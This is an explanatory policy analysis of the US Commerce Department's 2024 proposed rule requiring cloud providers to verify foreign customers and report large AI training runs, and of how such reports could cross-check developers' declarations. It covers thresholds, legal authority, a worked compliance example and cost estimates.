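# Cloud Providers' Customer Checks and Training-Run Reports as a Cross-Check on AI Developers

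## Cloud computing, customer checks and how the reporting proposal arose

Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Some versions would also require the companies to tell the government when a customer uses the rented machines to train a large AI model. The US Department of Commerce proposed both requirements in January 2024, for foreign customers only, but seems never to have finalized them. The stated aims were to keep foreign hackers off American servers and to learn when foreigners train AI models that could help with hacking. Cloud companies' reports could also be used to check what AI developers tell an authority about the models they train.

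### Renting chips and counting operations

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers adjust these numbers little by little as they process data. The 2024 proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, defines a training run very broadly as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Governments worry about the large runs, which use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

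Most developers do not own that many chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and judged that the expense made it impractical for most developers to build and maintain their own data centres. They therefore rent processing, storage or networks from a cloud provider, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer chooses what software to run, while the provider maintains the buildings and hardware. Large providers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle.

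A customer can rent a few servers in minutes with a credit card. Egan and Heim describe a longer process for renting enough chips to train a frontier model. The chips are scarce, so the customer has to request them in advance. The customer also wants them connected in one large cluster, and the bill runs to tens of millions of dollars, so the customer usually negotiates with the provider's sales team. The provider therefore knows about a very large order before the customer starts using the chips.

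Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication of two numbers. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.) The count for a whole run is

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

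where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the job actually achieves. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation. That comes to roughly 10^25 operations.

Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the first three numbers. This is why Egan and Heim call the total "easily identifiable" for a provider, and why they think a threshold in operations would not require anyone to look at the customer's data. That slightly overstates the case, because invoices don't show utilisation. Billing records give the maximum number of operations, and the provider has to estimate utilisation to get the actual number.

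### Know your customer in banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules originated in the fight against money laundering. US banks' KYC duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress extended in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must have a customer identification program, which sets out written procedures for verifying who its customers are. When a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control it or own at least 25 percent of it. The bank assesses each customer's risk, examines riskier customers more closely, continues monitoring after the account is open, and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury.

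According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers avoided reports by splitting their money across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. And it depends on international bodies that took decades to build, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to set common standards. Computing had no counterpart to any of this when Egan and Heim wrote.

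### A second record of the same event

If a developer tells an authority that it trained one model last year, using a given number of operations, the authority would ordinarily have only the developer's word for it. The declaration is more credible if the company that rented out the chips separately reports the same training run from its own records. To hide a run or understate its size, the developer would then need its provider to stay quiet too, or would have to keep the provider from noticing. Tax authorities check wages in the same way, by comparing what the employer reports with what the employee declares.

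The cross-check depends on the second party having records that it keeps for its own reasons, as an employer does with its payroll. A cloud provider has invoices, which it wants to be accurate so that it gets paid.

Egan and Heim wrote that oversight of computing would give the government a way to verify whether leading AI companies kept the voluntary safety and security commitments that seven of them had made to the White House in 2023. They also noted that if a future law applied to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, the provider could act as a "natural checkpoint". They saw these uses as a side benefit, and cloud billing records can't fully support the first. Chip-hours are evidence that a training run took place and of roughly how big it was, but they are weak evidence of whether the developer then tested the model for dangerous abilities or guarded it well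 against theft.

### From hackers' servers to training runs

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It responded to a problem that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, describes in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them for espionage or theft, and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which rent out an American provider's computing and may not track who their own customers are. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations that would require US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and would let the Secretary restrict accounts that attackers use. The order covered accounts in general and did not focus on AI.

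Eight months later, the Department of Commerce took its first step with an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks for views before drafting a rule. The notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), drew 21 comments, which indicated that providers knew little about their customers. Providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. Many commenters supported record-keeping duties, but most warned about cost. Some thought identity checks would fail because competent attackers know how to get past them, and others expected foreign customers to move to clouds outside the United States. These two objections also apply to AI developers, perhaps with more force, since a developer with tens of millions of dollars to spend can afford a front company or a foreign contract.

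The AI strand came from export policy. The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, Egan and Heim, then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the restrictions covered only the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent them over the internet. A bill before Congress would have banned such rentals outright. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because, they argued, American providers would lose market share and Chinese customers would turn to suppliers the US could not monitor.

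They argued that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the US government can neither recall it nor govern its use. A cloud provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. But US providers had no duty to find out who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI chips. They therefore proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, modeled on those used by banks, only for customers above a set threshold of computing operations.

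Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the size of the training runs behind OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, which would have covered a handful of models at the time. (They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4.) Providers would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much. The claim that the burden would be light depends on this and on conditions in 2023. By Egan and Heim's figures, training compute was doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would cover more developers each year, and they asked for regular reviews.

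Egan and Heim were fairly open about the weak points. A provider knows the type of chip, the hours and how the customer wants the machines connected, but it does not see code or data, and it can't always tell training from the everyday running of a finished model. A customer may rent two to four times the computing power used in the final training run, because developers also make trial runs and refinements. A customer could also split a project into pieces below the threshold, or spread it over several providers that don't share information, partly because antitrust law makes competitors wary of doing so. Each of these problems would affect a cross-check more than KYC, because a cross-check compares two figures that should match, while KYC only has to identify large customers.

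On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud providers report whenever a foreign person deals with them to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, each report had to contain at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run, which is the bare minimum for a cross-check. This duty was much narrower than the scheme Egan and Heim wanted, because it covered only cloud providers' foreign customers. They wanted a scheme that could also support domestic safety rules, and they left open the possibility of covering companies that train on their own machines. The order dealt with developers separately in section 4.2(a), which told Commerce to require reports directly from companies that were developing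 powerful models with dangerous potential uses or that held large computing clusters, including American companies training on their own machines.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 29 January 2024 combined customer identification from the Trump order with training-run reports from the Biden order. The department took comments until 29 April.

### What remains of the legal basis

The proposal (RIN 0694-AJ35) is in docket DOC-2021-0007 with the 2021 notice. In August 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Spring 2024 Semiannual Agenda of Regulations* (2024) listed it at the "final rule stage", meaning that officials intended to issue a binding rule next. The department seems to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists it as proposed but not enacted,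 based on a copy from March 2025.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, does not list the cloud rule as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The omission may be a hint about the rule's status, because the summary does list several related rules on information and communications technology. But it covers only rules that affect international trade, and a rule about cloud accounts could easily fall outside that category.

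The rule is still only a proposal, so US cloud providers do not have to send the government training-run reports under it, whatever its place on the agenda. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which Commerce released in November 2026, is a separate export rule that works through licences and did not revive the proposal.

Whether Commerce can still finish the rulemaking depends partly on its legal authority. Both executive orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over dealings with foreigners once he has declared a national emergency about a threat from abroad. President Obama declared the emergency behind these orders, over malicious cyber activity, on 1 April 2015, and it lapses unless the president renews it every year. President Trump most recently renewed it for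 another year on 24 March 2026, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). That notice lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency. It also records, as did the White House's notice of the same title (2025), that Order 14148 of 20 January 2025 revoked Order 14110.

Commerce could in principle issue a final rule on the customer-identification half of the proposal at any time, because the emergency and the president's instruction to the department are both still in force. The instruction on training-run reports is no longer in force. The emergency powers belong to the president, and an agency has only those he delegates to it. In Order 13984, Trump delegated authority to require identity checks and record-keeping and to restrict certain accounts. It would be a stretch to read that as including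 a standing duty to report what customers compute.

The explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers was in section 4.2(d) of the revoked order, but Order 13984 mentions sub-lessees, so part of that duty might survive.

Only the customer checks survived, and a cross-check on developers needs the training-run reports. A customer file can establish that a foreign company rents chips from a provider and who owns that company. It does not record whether the company trained a model in a given month or how large the model was, which is what a developer would have declared. Egan and Heim foresaw part of this difficulty. They suggested building on Order 13984 and issuing a new order if that one did not give enough authority. Because the cyber emergency is in force, a president could still restore the reporting requirement by executive order, without going to Congress.

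## What the 2024 proposal would have required of cloud providers

The Commerce Department proposed adding eleven sections, numbered 7.300 to 7.310, to Part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Five of them (7.302 to 7.306) cover customer identification. One, section 7.308, covers AI training and fills about a page and a half of the Federal Register. Only section 7.308 would have produced information to compare with a developer's declaration. It would have depended on the identification rules, because providers would have reported only foreign customers and needed to know which customers were foreign.

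### Identifying the customer

Under section 7.302, every US provider would write and follow a customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. Before opening an account, it would find out whether the customer and all of the customer's beneficial owners are US persons. From each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner it would collect at least:

- the full legal name or, for a company, every name under which it does business;
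- a street address, the locations from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country of organisation and the names of the beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

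The draft would require all of this "prior to opening an Account", which can't be quite right for the last item, since a customer has no logins until the account exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome and unnecessary.

The provider would then verify what the customer told it, using documents, other methods or both as it chose, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really was. Its program also had to specify when the provider would refuse or close an account, and on what terms a customer could use an account while checks were still going on. That last provision seems to conflict with another sentence in the same section, which calls for verification before the account opens. Commerce asked commenters whether it should allow early access at all.

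For companies, the important test is beneficial ownership. The draft defines a beneficial owner much as banking rules do, as an individual who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The 25 percent test is easy to apply, but few people can meet it. At most four people can each own a quarter of a company, and a start-up with ten equal investors has no one who does. Such a company's beneficial owners can be identified only through "substantial control". The draft does not define that term, and Commerce asked for comments on its meaning.

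Providers would have to keep the identity records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck its information from time to time. The retention rule covers names, documents and the results of checks, but not records of how many chips the customer used or for how long. Providers presumably keep invoices for longer than two years for tax reasons, but the proposal doesn't require them to keep usage records detailed enough for an authority to reconstruct a training run later.

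Section 7.304 would have required each provider to certify its program to Commerce every year. Most of the form concerns identity checks: the tools the provider uses, how many customers it has, how many foreign accounts it could not verify, and what it plans to do about them. Two items concern AI: the provider's procedures for noticing that a foreign person is renting computing to train a large model, and the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it uses to detect such a training run. Commerce could have used these answers to judge how much weight to give a provider's report of no training runs. Section 7.305 would have let Commerce demand a copy of the program within ten days, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit of its identification procedures. The draft has no provision for auditing the training reports themselves.

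A provider could get an exemption from much of this by running what the draft calls an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The program would have to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs of hacking, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and detect and respond to them. The board or a senior manager would have to approve it. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on the exemption after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Cooperating with law enforcement and belonging to an industry consortium that shares data on abuse would count in the provider's favour.

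The exemption does not cover section 7.308, so an exempt provider would still have to report training runs. This makes sense, since a program that is good at catching hackers may not detect a paying customer training a model. But an exempt provider would no longer have to collect the names of beneficial owners, even though its training reports would have to include them. It would also no longer have to explain to Commerce how it detects training runs, because that explanation is part of the certification from which it is exempt. The providers most likely to win an exemption are probably large ones with big security teams, which also rent out the largest clusters.

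(Section 7.307 lets the Secretary forbid or restrict accounts held by a foreign person, or by people in a foreign country, if there is evidence of hacking through US clouds. Each such order lasts up to a year unless the Secretary extends it. It has no direct bearing on AI training.)

### Why American developers' runs would go unreported

Under section 7.302, once a provider has verified that a customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons, "the Account will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". This exempts the account from the other identity rules and from section 7.308's duty to report training, which is in the same subpart. Section 7.308 itself also covers only transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person".

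The definition of a US person is broad and covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A French citizen who runs a Delaware company from San Francisco is therefore a US person, even without a green card. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all US companies, so a provider would ordinarily have nothing to report when one of them rents chips for a training run.

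The proposal would have been severely limited as a cross-check because the government would rarely have received both of the reports that Order 14110 called for on the same developer. The developers' own reports would have come mostly from American companies, while the cloud providers' reports would have covered only foreign customers.

Commerce could not easily have closed this gap by deleting the exclusion, because the emergency powers behind the proposal cover transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registries, argued in its comments that even the draft went too far, because a provider can identify its foreign customers only by collecting information from all its customers. That objection would apply much more strongly to a duty to report purely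 American training runs, which would probably need a different statute.

Suppose a Delaware company rents the chips, and an individual living in Singapore owns 40 percent of it. The customer is a US person but one beneficial owner is not, so the exclusion does not apply and the provider must verify the owner. It is less clear whether the provider must also report a training run. The company is training the model for itself, and nothing in the draft treats foreign ownership alone as making this a transaction "for, or on behalf of" the owner. However, the report form requires the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that the drafters expected reports in such cases, so a cautious provider would file one.

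Beneficial owners are harder to identify when the customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company, because a beneficial owner has to be an individual. The provider has to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches people. If a founder in Shanghai owns most of the parent company, the provider finds a foreign beneficial owner. If the parent is a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, there may be no individual who owns 25 percent, and the provider has to decide who exercises substantial control over the subsidiary. That could be the parent's chief executive abroad or the subsidiary's manager in California. If the provider chooses the manager, it would find only US persons and could treat the account as exempt, even though a foreign company decides what the subsidiary trains. Export rules handle this case better because they apply according to where the ultimate parent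 has its headquarters.

By the same logic, if an American developer signs the cloud contract through a subsidiary organised in Ireland, the customer is a foreign person and a large training run becomes reportable. A developer could thus decide whether the government is told about a run by choosing which of its companies signs the contract.

### What sets off a report

A provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the definition from its export regulations, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is so. An official may infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a provider could not have protected itself by telling its sales staff not to ask. But the definition would not have required it to search every customer's work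 for AI.

A covered transaction is one that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. A "transaction" is any proposed or completed transfer of value, so the duty can arise when the parties sign a contract, before any training begins. It can also arise later, if a change of plan means that a contract that wasn't covered now is.

The draft illustrates this with four examples:

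1. A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines. The model's specifications meet the technical conditions, so the transaction is covered.
2. A US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in credits for its cloud. It has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on training a large model, and the investment is therefore covered.
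3. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. The plan starts out below the technical conditions. During training, the US company changes the procedure or learns something new about the model's abilities, and now has reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction becomes covered at that point.
4. A US company trains a large model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report. The draft puts no duty on the owner of the building.

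The second example matters a good deal in practice, because large cloud companies have invested in AI developers partly in the form of computing. But in all four examples the provider knows an unusual amount about the training. In the first it has the specifications, in the second it has some reason, not given in the draft, to believe it knows the recipient's plans, and in the third and fourth it trains the model itself. None of the examples covers the case an authority would worry about most, a foreign customer that rents a large cluster without telling the provider what it is for.

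Commerce seems to have noticed the difficulty, because it asked commenters whether to adopt "Red Flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model. An obvious red flag would be an order for tens of thousands of connected AI chips.

### How large is large

The draft covers training runs for "dual-use foundation models" and for models with other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and is good at tasks that pose serious risks to security. To be covered, a model must also have capabilities that could help with hacking, such as finding software vulnerabilities or tricking people into giving away passwords. The draft gives no number for how large a training run must be to be reportable.

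No cloud provider could apply this test before a model exists. The draft definition therefore also covers any model that meets technical conditions Commerce would publish later in "interpretive rules". Those conditions might include the amount of computing used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

Until Commerce set its conditions, section 4.2(c)(iii) of Order 14110 supplied the test. To meet it, a model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of machines in a single data centre. The cluster had to be connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and have a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

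People often quote the first part and forget the second, which makes the test considerably narrower. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the cluster needs 100,000 chips. With chips two and a half times as fast it needs 40,000. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of exactly the required size reaches 10^26 operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

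or about 29 days. A cluster half that size reaches the same total in 58 days, but it never meets the interim test, however long it runs. A patient foreign developer could have trained a model of any size without setting off a report. Training across two buildings would have had the same effect, because the test counts only machines in one data centre.

The interim test lapsed when President Trump revoked the order, so a final rule issued today would have to set its own threshold. Reusing the old one, 10^26 operations, would be a poor choice. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous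 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the training that follows pre-training.

Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out in a reply to that post that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more. The statement also describes only one very capable company. A foreign developer with less efficient methods would need more operations to train an equally good model and might still exceed the threshold. Even so, a foreign developer about as skilled as Anthropic could have trained a model near the 2026 frontier on an American cloud without its provider having to report anything.

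BackslashN sees this as bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A cloud-reporting rule would be easier to fix, because Commerce could lower the reporting threshold. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a customer using 10,000 chips for a month, if each chip had a peak of 10^15 operations per second. Providers would then file more reports, many of them about models that raise no concern, and Commerce would have to lower the threshold again as training methods improved. Commerce had planned for such changes by leaving the technical conditions out of the rule itself.

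McCandlish's figure, for example, is a declaration that outsiders cannot check. If Anthropic rented the chips for those models, its cloud providers have invoices that would help confirm the figure. Under the 2024 proposal, those providers would not have sent Commerce a report, because Anthropic is a US company.

### From contract to corrected report

Suppose the proposal is in force, with the order's interim test as the threshold, and Fjordmodell, an invented Norwegian AI developer, wants to rent chips from a US provider. Its founder lives in Bergen and owns 30 percent of the company, so the provider verifies both the company and the founder before opening the account.

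On 1 March Fjordmodell signs a contract for 50,000 chips for 20 days, starting on 1 April. Each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, which gives the cluster 1.25 × 10^20 and satisfies the cluster condition. Fjordmodell expects 40 percent utilisation, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. That is under the threshold and the provider files nothing. (A nervous lawyer might have filed anyway. At 50 percent utilisation the same contract would yield 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the draft covers transactions that "could result" in a covered model.)

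On 10 April, Fjordmodell extends the contract to 40 days. The expected total rises to 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the transaction becomes covered. The provider has 15 calendar days, until 25 April, to send Commerce a report. If Fjordmodell had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had those 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider would have had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

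The part of the report about the customer largely repeats the identity file. It gives Fjordmodell's name and address, its country of organisation, its beneficial owners including the "ultimate" ones, the means and source of payment, the email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses used for the account with dates and times. It adds the location from which the training request came. The part about the training run contains:

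- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates, here 1 April and 10 May;
- information on training practices, including the model of the main AI chips (the draft garbles this phrase, but it can hardly mean anything else);
- the policies for storing the trained model's weights securely and controlling access to them;
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

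The provider has to certify that all of this is true, correct and complete. It knows some of the information from its own business and would have to ask Fjordmodell for the rest, most obviously the history of security incidents. The form has no field for the number of chips, their data centre or the name of the model. Without the number of chips, an official cannot recalculate the number of operations from the report alone.

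Commerce may ask for more information. If it asks on 2 May, the provider has until 17 May to reply. On 1 June the provider learns that one investor has held 28 percent of Fjordmodell through a holding company since before the contract. The report was therefore wrong when the provider filed it, and the provider must file a corrected one within 15 days, by 16 June.

Suppose that Fjordmodell's engineers did better than planned and averaged 50 percent utilisation over the 40 days. The run then used about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, a quarter more than the provider had estimated. The provider seems to have no duty to correct that number, because the draft requires a correction only when a report was "inaccurate when filed", and the figure was a fair estimate in April. The draft also does not require a final report once training ends. If Fjordmodell later declares the true total to an authority, its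 declaration will disagree with the cloud report even though both companies were honest.

The report as drafted is a forecast, filed when the provider knows the contract but not how much computing the customer will end up using. This is a serious flaw for a cross-check. Commerce could request additional information on matters of concern to national security, and that power might be enough to obtain the final figure, but an official would have to think to ask. An easy fix would be to require a short closing report of the chip-hours actually billed, which would be much more useful than the forecast.

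The civil penalty for a violation can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Fjordmodell's contract for 48 million chip-hours would be worth $144 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, so a provider that failed to report it could owe up to $288 million. Wilful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The draft also forbids making false statements to Commerce "indirectly through any other person", which seems to cover a customer that gives its provider false figures for the report. Collecting a penalty from a company in another country would be harder.

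### What it would cost, and whether providers could comply

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the upper one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 census count. The Bureau concedes that most of these resellers probably don't resell cloud computing. Because nobody had counted the providers, the estimated cost runs from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very informative.

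Identity checks account for nearly all of the upper figure. The customer identification programs would cost $71.5 million to run and $72.8 million to update. The Bureau estimated that reports from resellers and reports on AI training would together cost $15.2 million, or about 9 percent of the upper figure. It expected a training report to take 20 minutes on average. That may be enough time to fill in the customer's name and address, but surely not to establish whether anyone has stolen the customer's model weights in the past four years. The Bureau put the government's own costs at $409,200, but it assumed 500 notifications, with two officials spending ten hours on each at $102.30 an hour, which comes to about $1 million.

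The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought these figures were far too low. It pointed out that a census category closer to cloud computing contains more than 17,000 firms. It also cited a survey in which banks put the cost of one customer review at $500 to $4,500, compared with the Bureau's estimate of $39. One of its members estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. The comparison with banks probably overstates the cost for a web host with simple accounts. But the draft covers a very broad range of services, and the coalition seems right that many small firms would have paid to check customers who pose little risk.

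It also repeated the 2021 objection that hackers would get past the checks, and cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached the same conclusion in 2023. A stolen identity may be enough to rent a small server, but no provider rents out 50,000 scarce chips on that basis. An AI developer would need a more convincing cover, such as a front company.

The coalition called the trigger for training reports unworkable for two reasons. First, the draft doesn't say which models count. Almost any AI model could help a criminal with something, so until Commerce published its technical conditions, a careful provider would have to report every foreign customer that used AI. Second, Commerce could not lawfully set those conditions through interpretive rules, because a rule that creates new obligations requires public notice and comment. The second argument is strong, and the Bureau strengthened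 it by describing its future determination as "binding". The remedy is to put a numerical threshold in the rule and invite comments on it. Each later change would need the same procedure, which is a real drawback when the right threshold changes every year.

The other reason, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, is that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers, have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training a model, and lack the staff to judge whether the model meets technical conditions. This is probably true of ordinary hosting companies, but it would hardly matter, because they have nothing like a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second and could not host a covered run under the order's interim test. Commerce could have reassured most of the coalition's members by exempting providers that operate no cluster above a stated size.

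The objection is much weaker for the few companies that do rent out such clusters. Their sales teams negotiate orders of that size in advance, as Egan and Heim described. A provider that signs such a contract with an AI developer is at least aware of a high probability that the developer will train a model, which is all the knowledge standard requires. Some doubt remains because the customer might want the chips to run a finished model for its users. A presumption based on the size of the order, similar to the red flags that Commerce asked about, would settle most such cases, and the customer could rebut it.

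The coalition's solution was to let providers rely on a customer's certificate stating whether its model meets the technical conditions. That would make the rule easier to follow, but it would also remove most of the value of the cloud report as a second source, since a developer willing to mislead the government about a training run would presumably mislead its provider too. The coalition modelled this approach on a broadcasting regulation that lets distributors of television programmes rely on certificates from the programme makers, unless the distributor knows, or should have known, that a certificate is false. With the same exception here, a provider could accept a customer's certificate only if the chip-hours on its own invoices were compatible with it.

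## What a cloud provider can measure about a customer's training run

Cloud providers measure how much computing each customer uses so they can bill for it, and they monitor their machines to keep them working. From these records, a provider can calculate the most operations a customer could have carried out. It is harder to establish how many the customer actually carried out, and harder still to tell whether those operations were used to train a model.

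### What providers already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) sorts this data into layers, based on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers. The top layer is billing. Every provider knows which hardware a customer requested and how many hours the customer had access to it, and the customer can hardly falsify either. But a customer that reserves a cluster for 90 days pays for all 90, including days when its engineers are fixing a bug and the chips are idle. Chip-hours therefore measure how long the customer had access to the chips, not exactly how much it used them.

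Beyond billing data, a provider can measure how much power the cluster draws, how much data passes between its machines, and how much enters and leaves the cluster. Providers collect these measurements for maintenance, and some charge for data that enters or leaves. A customer can alter these patterns by changing its job, though this would probably slow the job down.

Some providers also log activity inside each machine, such as how busy the chips' cores and memory are. But a customer that rents bare metal (a whole server without the provider's software on it) runs the operating system itself, so the provider can't simply read the chips' counters. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside the server.

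By design, providers do not collect the customer's code, data or training settings. Their terms generally let them look at this material only with permission, to maintain the cluster, or when legally compelled. So a provider ordinarily doesn't know the model's name, how many parameters it has, what data it was trained on or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. It knows how many terabytes the customer stores with it, but not which files hold model weights.

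Billing data alone would be useful to a government. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that the department collect figures every six months on how much computing US providers contract to each region of the world. They expected this to require little extra work because providers probably track these totals already.

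### Which answers the provider could vouch for

The training report in the 2024 proposal mixes facts that the provider measures with facts that only the customer has. The table separates them.

| Item in the report | What the provider knows from its own records | What it must take from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and owners | The results of its identity checks | The statements and documents it checked |
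| Payment | The card, account or wallet that paid | Who ultimately supplied the money |
| Internet addresses and access times | Its own logs | Where the users really were, if they connected through a relay |
| Model of AI chip | All of it | Nothing |
| Start and completion dates | When the customer had the chips, and when power and traffic rose and fell | The plan, and which of the activity belonged to this run |
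| Number of operations | Chip-hours, and sometimes how busy the chips were | The type of arithmetic, and the share of the work that went into this model |
| Other training practices | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Storage of model weights and access to them | Which storage and security services the customer bought | Its actual policies |
| Security breaches in the past four years | Breaches of the provider's own systems | All other breaches |

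Only the information in the middle column can corroborate a developer's declaration. For example, a developer might tell an authority that it keeps its model weights encrypted and lets twelve employees use them. If the provider reports the same thing because the developer told it so, the authority still has no independent evidence for the claim.

Industry groups made a related complaint to Commerce in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which says providers "do not readily have access" to information such as their customers' training practices or cybersecurity practices. The groups were right about cybersecurity but slightly overstated the case on training practices. The draft counts the model of chip as a training practice, and the provider knows the model because it chose and installed the chips.

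The draft would have made this worse, because the provider's certificate covered the whole report and there was no way to mark where each answer came from. Commerce could have fixed that easily by having the provider label each answer as measured, checked, or passed on without checking.

### From chip-hours to operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has consumed. The simple version multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time the customer had them. Consider a customer that rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. With numbers 16 binary digits (bits) long, a common choice in training, each chip has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. The ceiling is

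$$20{,}000 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{26}\ \text{operations}$$

No chip runs at its peak for three months. At 40 percent utilisation, the customer gets about 6 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold in Order 14110. It would need about 65 percent utilisation to cross that threshold. An official would probably be right to guess that the customer stayed below it, but couldn't confirm this from the invoice.

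Even the ceiling depends on the peak speed assumed for the chip. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the peak speed used above, that many chips would deliver about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. They may have assumed a slower version of the chip or allowed for idle time. A reporting rule would have to specify a peak speed for each chip, or two honest providers could report quite different figures for identical rentals.

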